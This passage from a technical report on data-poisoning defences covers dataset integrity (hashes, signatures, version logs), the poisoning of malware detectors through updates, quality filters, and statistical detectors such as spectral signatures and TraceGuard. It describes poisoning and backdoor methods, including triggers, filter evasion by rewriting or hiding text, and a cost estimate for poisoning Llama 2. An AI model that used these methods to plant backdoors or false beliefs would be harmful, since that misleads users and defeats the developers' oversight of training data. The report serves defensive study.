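Keeping the data exactly as the curators approved them (integrity) conflicts with keeping them current. The simplest way to protect integrity is to freeze the repository, but frozen data go out of date. Keeping the data current requires frequent changes, any of which could come from an attacker.

### How a hash detects a change

A hash check against swapped pictures has four steps:

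1. When the maintainers collect a picture, they run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns it into a 256-bit number, h.
2. They publish h next to the picture's address and caption.
3. Later, the developer's download software fetches whatever is now at the address and computes its hash, h′.
4. If h′ = h, the software keeps the picture. If not, it discards it.

Changing a single pixel gives an image a completely different SHA-256 hash, and SHA-256 is designed to make it infeasible to build a second file with the same hash. Comparing a downloaded file's hash with the published one therefore stops split-view poisoning, provided that the published hash is correct. Download programs have often skipped this comparison. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each, only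 one per dataset checked them.

The hash check also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who enforced the check would have discarded 62% of the pictures still available, though almost all of them were probably harmless.

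A perceptual hash gives similar-looking pictures the same or nearly the same value. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's perceptual hash. Clean-label poison may match without being designed to, because perceptual hashes are meant to ignore faint changes.

No kind of hash can detect poisoning that happened before the hash was computed, because later checks only compare the data with the poisoned copy. The same problem arises when maintainers add hashes to an old dataset. Unless they have kept the original files, any picture that an attacker swapped before the hashes were added becomes the reference copy.

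### Signatures, histories and access

Other measures protect against attackers whom a hash alone would not stop.

| Measure | Attack it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each item | Swapping a file after collection (split-view poisoning) | Poison in the first copy |
| Digital signature | Swapping a file and its published hash together | Poison that the signer approved |
| Append-only version history | Secretly deleting entries or restoring an old copy | Poison that arrives as a normal update |
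| Provenance record | More data from a source that curators know is bad | Poison from sources nobody suspects |
| Access control with a second approver | Changes by one insider or through one stolen account | Poison from outside contributors |
| Random or delayed snapshot | Brief edits timed for a scheduled copy (frontrunning) | Edits that nobody notices |

Signatures are needed because someone who breaks into the server can replace a picture and then change its hash in the list to match. To prevent this, the curator computes one hash for the whole list and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can make a new one. The developer has to get the public key from somewhere other than that server, or the intruder could replace it too.

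Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include dataset signing among the defences against people who can influence training data. Signing works against someone who tampers with the data after the curator signs it, but not against a volunteer who contributes poisoned data beforehand, because the curator signs that data too.

A valid signature also does not show that a dataset is the latest version. An insider could put back last year's copy, which has a perfectly good signature from last year. A version history can expose this if each entry includes the hash of the one before:

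eₙ = H(recordₙ, eₙ₋₁)

Here recordₙ describes the nth change, H is the hash function and eₙ is the resulting link in the chain. Altering an old record changes every later link, so an outside auditor who has kept only the newest link can detect the change. Carlini and colleagues suggest going further with public logs, like those that record websites' security certificates. A compromised maintainer who gave different datasets to different customers would then risk discovery.

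The NSA and its partners recommend treating even a cropped or resized picture as a new entry, with a note of what changed. They also want developers to check the database's certificate at the start of every training run and, if the check fails, to abort the run and audit the database. If curators must delete something, such as personal data, they could keep its hash and the reason for deletion in the history.

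Provenance records are most useful after somebody discovers an attack. If curators record where each item came from, when it arrived and how they processed it, they can find all the data from the source of the attack and every model trained on that data. For pictures and other media, part of this record can accompany the file as signed "content credentials". The NSA and its partners caution that these credentials do not show whether the content is true.

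Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend separating duties, requiring approval for changes and keeping audit logs to guard against insiders. In practice, the person who proposes a change to the data should not be able to approve it or edit the log. This rule also limits the damage from a stolen password.

### Random and delayed snapshots

Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, as Carlini and colleagues propose, would make frontrunning a matter of luck. Suppose a bad edit survives for Δ hours before a volunteer removes it, and copying the whole site takes T hours. An attacker who cannot predict when the software will reach an article has a chance of about Δ/T that the edit is there at the right moment. The share of articles protected is therefore about

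1 − Δ/T

For the English Wikipedia, Δ averages 2.5 hours. If copying were spread over 24 hours, about 90% of articles would be safe from a single edit. The protection is weaker if the attacker has many accounts and keeps restoring the edit.

The other proposal is to delay each copy while trusted editors make corrections. Volunteers made half of their reversions within five minutes of the bad edit and 90% within a day, so 10% of those bad edits would remain after a one-day delay, compared with 50% after five minutes. Only trusted editors' corrections should count, because otherwise an attacker could use the delay to delete good text. The percentages exclude bad edits that nobody noticed and reverted. Attackers could also target rarely edited articles or languages with few volunteers.

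A one-day delay helps protect an encyclopedia's integrity and hardly makes it less current. General web crawls are much harder to protect because nobody reviews changes to most web pages, and there is no trusted original to compare them with. Carlini et al. and the government agencies both suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. This would stop an attacker who controls one domain, but it might not stop a propaganda network, which spreads its claims by copying them widely.

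### How a malware detector ages

Malware detection provides some of the best measurements of how outdated training data affect a model. Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, sometimes by submitting early versions to public scanning tools and revising them until nothing flags them, according to research cited in *Trident* (2026). Researchers call such changes in the data a model receives "concept drift".

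For *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on later apps without retraining. The table shows the results for one kind, and the other three declined by similar amounts. The F1 score combines the share of malware that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

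| Apps tested | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Within a few years, the detector was missing half of all malware. It did not raise more false alarms, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the decline.

F1 scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered from 2019 to 2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. The dataset may explain part of this, because Haque and colleagues found less malware for 2017 and for 2023 onwards, and the F1 score tends to fall when malware is rarer, even if the detector is equally good at recognising it. The share of malware missed is the better measure because it does not depend on how common malware is. How quickly a detector ages also depends on the data. On an older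 collection of Android apps, the F1 score of the same kind of detector fell from 86% to 67% and then levelled off.

Retraining helps a model stay accurate as the data changes. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) compared a model that they never updated with one that they retrained at regular intervals and one that they retrained only when the data had changed noticeably. The model retrained only after noticeable changes was far more accurate than the one never updated. It was also usually within 1% of the regularly retrained model, with much less retraining. But updating doesn't always work well. *CITADEL* (2025) describes an earlier updating method that missed almost no malware among LAMDA's apps from after 2017, because it increasingly classified harmless apps as malware too.

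All of this shows that an outdated detector misses new threats, but not that outdated data are easier to poison. A repository that nobody updates cannot take in new poisoned data. Updates help against poisoning in narrower ways, by letting curators withdraw data once they discover an attack and add examples of new attacks.

### How updates let poison in

Some malware detectors come with a drift detector, a second model that picks out the new programs least like the old training data. Analysts label these programs and add them to the training set. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested an attack on this process. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain a hidden pattern. The analysts correctly label them harmless, and the retrained classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless programs.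 The attacker then adds the pattern to malware.

In one test on Android apps, about 87% of malware with the pattern evaded the retrained classifier. About 72% had already evaded the original classifier, because the researchers had designed the pattern to look harmless, so the poison added about 15 percentage points. The test also favoured the attacker, since Yang and colleagues assumed that every program added in the update was poisoned.

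The attacker also has to get the malware past the drift detector, which would otherwise send it to an analyst. More poison sometimes made this harder. Some drift detectors learned to place programs with the pattern further from ordinary harmless ones, so they flagged the attacker's malware as unusual. Operators should not rely on this side effect of how those detectors work. *ADAPT* (2025), which introduces another updating method, calls defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge.

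When a model's behaviour changes, its operator needs to know whether the cause is drift or an attack. The NSA and its partners' rule of thumb is that slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack, but this can mislead in both directions. The sharp fall in F1 scores between 2016 and 2017 involved no poisoning, and a good backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned files in a repository could also add them gradually, contributing 25 a month for ten months.

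### One way to update

Suppose a company maintains a repository for training a malware detector and receives 10,000 new apps each month. A cautious update would have four steps.

The company first puts the new apps in quarantine, a separate store that no training program can read. It computes their hashes, signs the list of hashes and records who supplied each app. It then waits, say for 30 days. Reliable labels for malware usually arrive late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes, so waiting improves the labels. It also gives people time to report bad sources, but the detector learns about new malware a month later.

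Next, the company compares the proposed version with earlier snapshots. It lists what the update would add, change and remove, and checks removals as carefully as additions. It also looks for a supplier whose contributions have suddenly grown or an odd feature that many new apps share. Comparing only with last month's snapshot would show 25 files from the patient attacker, or 0.25% of the batch. Comparing with a year-old snapshot would show all 250, though the company would still need some reason to connect them.

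The third step is to train one trial model on the old and new data together, and another on the old data alone. Training on the new batch alone is not enough, because some backdoors appear only when the two sets are combined. The company should train each model several times, since whether a backdoor takes hold can depend on chance. It then tests the models on the same mix of old and recent apps. A good update should improve results on recent apps without making them much worse on old ones. A change in results on kinds of apps that the new batch barely covers would need an explanation.

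Testing a trial model is unlikely to reveal a backdoor if the tests don't include its trigger. For a large language model, training a full-sized trial model may also cost too much. A developer could use a smaller one, but larger models sometimes learn backdoors more easily, so the small model might pass the tests while the large one still learns the backdoor.

If the update passes, a second person approves it and the company signs the new version. The company keeps the previous versions of the data and the models trained on them. Restoring clean data does not fix a model already trained on poisoned data, so the company must also go back to an older model or train a new one. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the inability to return to an earlier version as a weakness of deployed systems, and they note that a malicious insider might block such a return.

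If the company learns in October that a supplier has been sending poison since March, the last trusted version is from February, and returning to it would leave the detector eight months out of date. But if the company has kept each monthly batch separate, it can start from February's version, add the later batches without that supplier's apps and retrain. An attacker might also plant obvious poison to scare the company into using an old detector that misses the attacker's newer malware, but this is less of a risk if the company can rebuild quickly.

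### What official guidance asks for

The NSA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with partners that include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide, which is voluntary.

The document covers most of the measures above. It also asks organisations to check a dataset for malicious material before storing it and to clean the data again before each training run. They should consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poison can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known compromises. Organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly should avoid using them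 until better ways of establishing trust exist.

The guidance does not specify how long to hold new data or how often to update a model, leaving both to be decided for each application. It also prescribes no method for filtering out malicious data at web scale, which the agencies call "a best-effort endeavor." They suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, provided that these are few, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this does little against a backdoor.

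### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the two articles most relevant to a repository apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the version amended in July 2026, requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data appropriately, including where the data came from and how providers label, clean and update them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The article does not mention poisoning, hashes or signatures. Its wording suits accidental errors better than attacks, because a clean-label example may contain no error a reviewer could find.

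Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data and pretrained components. The article does not specify which measures count, how to test them or how much poisoning a system should withstand. Because the measures are required only "where appropriate", a provider could also argue that a particular system needs none.

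Other parts of Article 15 are relevant to keeping data up to date. A system must perform consistently throughout its life, and a malware detector not updated since 2014 would fail to do so. If a system continues to learn after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become its future training data. The law therefore calls for both data integrity and up-to-date data, but gives no guidance for when the two conflict.

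The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current dates for Articles 10 and 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. The dates changed partly because the technical standards meant to turn these general duties into specific methods were late.

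Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption does not specify whether retraining an unchanged model on new data counts as a significant change, so a provider might be able to keep updating an old system's data for years without meeting either article.

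## What quality filters remove and what they let through

A signed and up-to-date dataset can still contain poison that its curators approved by mistake. Curators therefore also have to judge the data, and the standard in most proposals is "high quality". This can mean that a text is well written, accurate, relevant to the model's purpose or free of malicious intent. A text often has some of these qualities but not others, as possible training texts for a medical chatbot show.

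| Text | Well written | Accurate | Relevant | Free of malicious intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged study of a vaccine's dangers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nurse's misspelt but correct forum post | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old textbook with a dose that doctors no longer use | Yes | No longer | Yes | Yes |
| True reports of a drug's side effects, posted in bulk by a rival firm to influence chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
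| Good report of a tennis match | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Most filters for web text measure something close to the first quality, so they would tend to keep the forged study and might well discard the nurse's post.

### How a filter scores a page

Dolma 3 is the training data for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers reduced 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl to 9.7 billion.

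| Step | What the software removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and language identification | Blocklisted sites, very short or long pages, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, spam phrases, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pages that differ only slightly, for example in their headers | 9.8 billion |
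| Removal of repeated passages | Extra copies of long passages that occur on many pages | 9.7 billion |

The developers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored each page with a quality classifier they had trained to tell "good" text from ordinary web pages. The good examples were instructions with model-written answers, simple explanations from a Reddit forum and two collections of chatbot conversations.

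The classifier uses fastText, a fast and simple method that turns each word into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the whole page. If v is the average, the score is in simplified form

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · v + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The score estimates how likely the page is to have come from the good examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the good examples for a very similar classifier, DCLM's, are mostly instructions and answers to questions. A high score therefore means that a page resembles that kind of text, whether or not the page is true. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" hardly affects the score, because it replaces one word in an average over hundreds. A short comment also has little effect on the score of the page it is on. The comments Graf and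 colleagues inserted averaged 37.5 words, less than 4% of a 1,000-word page.

The developers used the scores to decide how often each page appears in training. In one of their examples, they drop the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. If 36 poisoned pages reached the top 5%, the training data would contain about 250 copies of them, though these may affect the model less than 250 different poisoned pages would.

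The other steps do not measure truth or intent either. A blocklist comes closest to measuring intent, because someone has judged each site on it, but it covers only known sites. The first version of the corpus, described in *Dolma* (2024), also removed sentences that a classifier rated as toxic, about 1% of the data, but this does not catch poisoned text written in polite language. Deduplication would reduce five hundred identical pages about a herbal cure to one, unless the writer reworded each copy. Dolma 3 keeps the most recently crawled page from each group of near-identical pages, so a slightly altered copy could replace the original.

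Some newer filters try to assess accuracy. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its pipeline with four others and finds that C4 and DCLM do not address factual accuracy and that FineWeb and Nemotron-CC capture it only partly. In the *CORTEX* pipeline, several large language models rate a sample of pages on accuracy and other criteria, and a much smaller model learns to imitate their average rating. A second small model scores individual sentences and drops the low-scoring ones, which might remove a bad comment from a good page.

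However, these accuracy scores are only language models' estimates. The large models may detect a claim that contradicts common knowledge, but they can't determine from the text alone whether a new clinical trial took place. They may also miss a false claim because they learned it from their own training data.

### Rewriting a page to raise its score

For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers meant to recognise educational text. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. With a pass mark of 3, 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

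Part of the problem came from the classifiers' training data, which a larger language model had scored. Such a model scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points higher than human raters did. The gap may be smaller for typical pages, because the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting. All three classifiers also build on a model that accepts at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words. Unless a developer splits up longer pages, poison near the end may not affect the score.

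Style filters are a weaker defence against website owners than against commenters, because an owner can rewrite a whole page, while a commenter can change only a small part of it.

A filter can also make unwanted text more common. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 documents containing benchmark questions into 99,965 web pages and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from two well-known benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that 5%, these questions become about 20 times as common in the training data. Poison written as questions and answers might become more common in the same way, though the experiment did not include any.

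### False medical articles

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which they poisoned the Pile, a large open collection of training text, with false articles that were well written and relevant. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write the articles, then trained models on versions of the Pile in which these replaced some of the real text.

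The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on a chosen subject. The resulting models gave more false answers on that subject and more harmful answers on other medical subjects. They then tested a smaller amount of poison. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of answers contained false information at this level of poisoning, but the increase is more informative because clean models also make mistakes.

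The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These are mostly multiple-choice tests covering all of medicine, so a model can do well on them and still write falsehoods about vaccines, especially if few of the questions concern vaccines. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4o also scored about the same on medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

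Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the poison must again make up 0.001% of all the data. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would be enough. For a false belief without a trigger, the best predictor of success is probably the poisoned share of the text on the same question, which for vaccines must have been far higher than 0.001%. The experiment did not test these possibilities separately.

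The researchers did not test a filter, because they put the articles straight into the dataset. But nothing in a pipeline like Dolma 3's would reject a fluent article for being false. Human inspection may fail too. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team showed that someone could hide such an article in a web page's code, where a crawler could collect it but a person viewing the page would not see it.

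Instruction tuning and prompt changes did not repair the poisoned models, so the team developed software to check their answers. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks the claims about them against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the software caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one in five of its warnings was false. That proportion would be higher in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

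This check screens what the model writes, so the poison stays in both the training data and the model. A developer could in principle run the same comparison on training documents, but it might then reject genuine new research as well as fabrications, because the knowledge graph would contain neither.

### Attacks on the selection method

Some developers select training images by their similarity to a small trusted set. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, describe how the makers of DINOv2, an image model, chose 142 million pictures from 1.2 billion on the web. Software turned each web picture x and each trusted picture s into lists of numbers, f(x) and f(s), and compared them using

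f(x) · f(s) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(s)‖)

This value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. An attacker who knows f, or has a similar model, could alter a picture until it scores well. Shafahi and colleagues altered their poisoned frog pictures in a similar way.

Gupta and Passerone propose a detector that checks the selected pictures before training. They trained it on up to 500 of 1,000 photographs, half of them altered to fool an image classifier. The best version made no mistakes on the remaining photographs, even when trained on only 100. It also worked well on two collections of faces, but less well on pictures altered by the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that will fool a model.

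These results do not show that the detector stops poisoning. The altered pictures were adversarial examples, and the researchers did not train a model on them or run them through a selection pipeline. Most of the alterations were also fairly large, up to a tenth of the range of pixel values, which is about three times the limit Geiping and colleagues used for their poison.

In *Curation Leaks* (2026), researchers tested an attack on data selection by planting pictures with misleading captions in data that a program called TRAK was scoring for its usefulness in training. Captions that named only an unrelated concept, such as ratatouille, scored too low to be useful to the attacker. Captions that combined the concept with the picture's correct label kept a high score. The attack was meant to leave detectable information in the trained model rather than make it misbehave, but an attacker could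 disguise other poison in the same way.

People can also steer a model by choosing between examples, without writing anything. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies image generators that retrain on their own pictures after users have picked the ones they like. When ordinary users chose the pictures, one generator produced a large proportion of aeroplanes and cars, the classes they preferred. Malicious users could push it in another direction by choosing falsely.

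An attacker could also target the examples of good text used to train a filter. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM classifier, accepted Reddit threads as examples if they had at least three comments and the best comment had a score of at least 5. A few accounts working together could create threads that meet this standard in a future collection. One thread would hardly affect the classifier, but many could raise the scores it gives similar pages.

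### Benefits and costs

Filtering still makes poisoning harder. Rules about symbols and repetition remove some of the crudest poison. Dolma 3's filters passed about 5.5% of pages poisoned with Graf and colleagues' comments, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. The filters therefore removed about 95% of the poisoned pages but lowered their share of all pages with comments by only about a quarter. Removing so many pages helps more against a backdoor, which depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, than against a false belief.

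Filtering can also reduce the number of sources that curators have to trust. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in Alber and colleagues' dataset came from unmoderated web sources, which a developer could leave out. Some of the remaining text would still be inaccurate, since even PubMed, the main index of medical research, includes papers on outdated treatments.

A documented filter also makes audits easier. Dolma 3's developers divided their web pages into 480 groups by topic and quality score. If they heard about a vaccine misinformation campaign, they could start with the health pages instead of searching all 9.7 billion documents, and see which filtering steps the false pages had passed.

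One drawback of language filters is that they remove text in minority dialects. The filter for the first Dolma corpus rejected any page that the software rated less than 50% likely to be English. This removed 61.69% of the web data by size, most of it presumably in other languages. The threshold for Dolma 3 is 65%, so a page in Jamaican Patois that scored 60% would pass the older filter but fail the newer one, even if its content were accurate.

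Filters can also remove specialist text. Dolma 3's developers removed academic papers that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which could exclude a useful list of drug doses. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that one of the educational classifiers scored some of the 26 subject areas they tested much lower than others.

Filters that remove specialist text can make poisoning easier. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 genuine articles on a rare disease and 20 false ones in polished prose. If a filter removes 900 of the genuine articles because of their tables and jargon, but only 10 of the false ones, the false share of articles on that disease rises from about 2% to 9%.

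Attackers can also test their text on open filters before publishing it, but private filters may not be much safer. According to *FLUX* (2026), most pipelines for Common Crawl share largely the same core design, so an attacker who tests text on a public filter also learns something about private ones. Secrecy would also make it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses such as the high scores given to text in Wikipedia's style.

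### Using a small trusted set

People can check a small dataset by hand. At two minutes per document, 10,000 documents would take about 330 hours, while the 3.15 billion web documents in Dolma 3's final mixture would take more than 50,000 working years. A few thousand checked documents are far too few to pretrain a language model, but they give a developer a reliable reference for comparison.

Li and colleagues list three uses for a small clean dataset after training: detecting a poisoned model, recognising poisoned inputs and restoring normal behaviour. Fine-pruning, one way to restore normal behaviour, removes suspicious neurons and then retrains the model on clean data. Clean data could also help to find these neurons. In the traffic-sign network in *BadNets*, for example, some neurons were active only when the sticker was present, so they would stay inactive on clean images. A large filtered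 dataset is less reliable because it may still contain signs with the sticker. Those signs would activate the neurons, which may then look normal, and retraining on them could reinforce the backdoor.

A trusted set can also supply private test questions, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list as one defence against people who can influence training data. Doctors could write open-ended questions about treatments where false advice would do the most harm, then mark the model's answers themselves. Such a test would be more likely to expose vaccine misinformation than the five medical benchmarks were, but only if it included questions about vaccines.

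## Finding or outvoting poisoned examples with statistics

A quality filter scores each page separately, so it passes a poisoned page that resembles a good one. Statistical defences use the whole dataset. Some look for a group of examples that a model treats differently from the rest, and delete that group before the final training run. Others leave the poison in place, train many models on separate parts of the data, and have them vote on each prediction, so a few bad examples can change only a few votes. Both kinds work on the data or the training procedure, unlike scanners that inspect a finished model.

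### Spectral signatures

In raw pixels, a small trigger is hard to tell from the natural differences between photographs. But it predicts the attacker's label very well, so training amplifies it, and poisoned images stand apart from clean ones in the network's later layers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find and remove poison:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
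2. For every image xᵢ with a given label, record the network's internal representation R(xᵢ), a list of numbers from one of its later layers.
3. Centre these lists by subtracting their average, R̄.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred lists vary most.
5. Give each image the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
6. Delete the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on what remains.

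Suppose each representation is a single number, with 95 clean images close to 0 and five poisoned ones at 20. The average is about 1. Each image's score is its squared distance from that average, so the clean images score about 1 and the poisoned ones about 19² = 361. The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method deletes one and a half times that many, starting with the highest scores.

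Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to one label. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of their 16 main runs and left between 1 and 57 in the other seven. After retraining, the network gave the attacker's answer about as rarely as one trained without poisoned images, and its accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

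They also proved that the method can separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here the two μ's are the average representations of clean and poisoned images, σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and ε is the poison's share of the images with that label. The condition requires the averages to be further apart when the share is smaller, with a distance of about 11σ at 5%, 24σ at 1% and 245σ at 0.01%. The method can work at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

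A smaller share of poisoned examples can therefore make detection harder while hardly weakening the attack. If a developer doubles the clean data, the same 250 poisoned examples may work as well as before but become harder to find.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed a related method in the same month, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a network relies on different features when it gives clean and poisoned examples the same label. It labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because of the sign's usual features, but labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of its sticker.

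The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activity of its last hidden layer for each example, and sorts these records by label. The defender then compresses each record to ten numbers and uses a standard clustering program to split the examples with each label into two groups.

The program makes two groups even when the data are clean, so the defender must decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to train a new network without one group and then use it to classify that group. The new network gives most clean examples the label they already have, but it classifies poisoned stop signs as stop signs. Comparing the sizes of the groups takes less computation and also gives a clue. Examples under a clean label split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas those under a label with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

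In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The program split the reviews labelled negative into a group of 4,798, whose typical words included "bad" and "dull", and a group of 479, whose typical words included the signature, "good" and "fun". A person could have recognised the attack from these word lists.

The method identified all the poison in the film reviews and traffic signs without error, and was 99.97% accurate on handwritten digits. Clustering the digits' raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate. However, poison made up about 10% to 33% of the examples with the targeted label in these tests, far more than an attacker may need.

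### Poison that leaves no separate trace

Spectral signatures and activation clustering work only if poisoned examples form a distinct group inside the network, and some attacks avoid this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The researchers specified which category to check and used the method to flag 135 images. In most tests it flagged none of the poisoned images, and in the best one it flagged almost half of them. A random choice of 135 images would have included about 17. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activation clustering can fail in the same way when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

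A web-scale dataset could also contain poison from several attackers. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing defences on CIFAR-10 poisoned with seven attacks at once. One defence stopped the attacks only by discarding so much data that the network was useless. Spectral signatures did best among the rest, but three attacks still worked almost every time. Each attack targeted a different label, and spectral signatures and activation clustering examine one label at a time, so the number of attacks may be only part of the explanation, and some triggers may have been hard to separate from clean data.

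Alex and colleagues proposed BaDLoss, a defence that compares how quickly the network learns each example. Some backdoors are unusually easy to learn and others unusually hard, so BaDLoss discards the examples whose progress over 30 rounds of training differs most from that of 250 known clean images. It cut the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on traffic signs, compared with 64.5% and 84.3% for the other defences. But it always discards 40% of the data. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so at least four fifths of the CIFAR-10 images it discarded were clean.

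### Looking for what an attack needs

Attackers can redesign their poison to pass a known test, so *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for properties that poison cannot lose without becoming less effective. A small number of examples can change a model only if they repeat some pattern and push the model in the same direction. TraceGuard, released in September 2026, searches collections of captioned pictures for signs of this before anyone trains on them. It compares the pictures and captions by using public models to turn them into lists of numbers.

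Suppose an attacker adds the phrase "red kettle" to the captions of several hundred unrelated photographs. For each example i, TraceGuard finds the ten examples j with the most similar pictures and calculates

support(i) = (1/10) Σⱼ similarity(caption i, caption j)

A beach photograph captioned "red kettle" has low support, because similar photographs have captions about beaches. TraceGuard makes the same comparison in the other direction, from captions to pictures, and uses two more measurements of how far the two sets of neighbours disagree. It also measures how often a phrase occurs in the whole collection, and how much the support rises when it deletes a phrase from the caption.

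An unusual but harmless picture can score highly on any one of these six measurements, so TraceGuard combines them into five rankings and counts how many of them have each example in the top 10%. It looks for a cut-off that separates examples with high counts from the rest, then checks whether the suspicious examples share an uncommon phrase that also occurs further down the ranking. The defender does not need to know the type of attack or the amount of poison.

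In tests of 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best of the three other filters removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases, although one of those 13 attacks had barely worked even without a defence.

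Removing most of the poison was not always enough. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned examples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time afterwards, compared with 93.1% before. In a separate run, removing only the poison TraceGuard had found left a success rate of 79.0%, while removing all the poison left 1.6%. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples left behind can matter more than the percentage removed.

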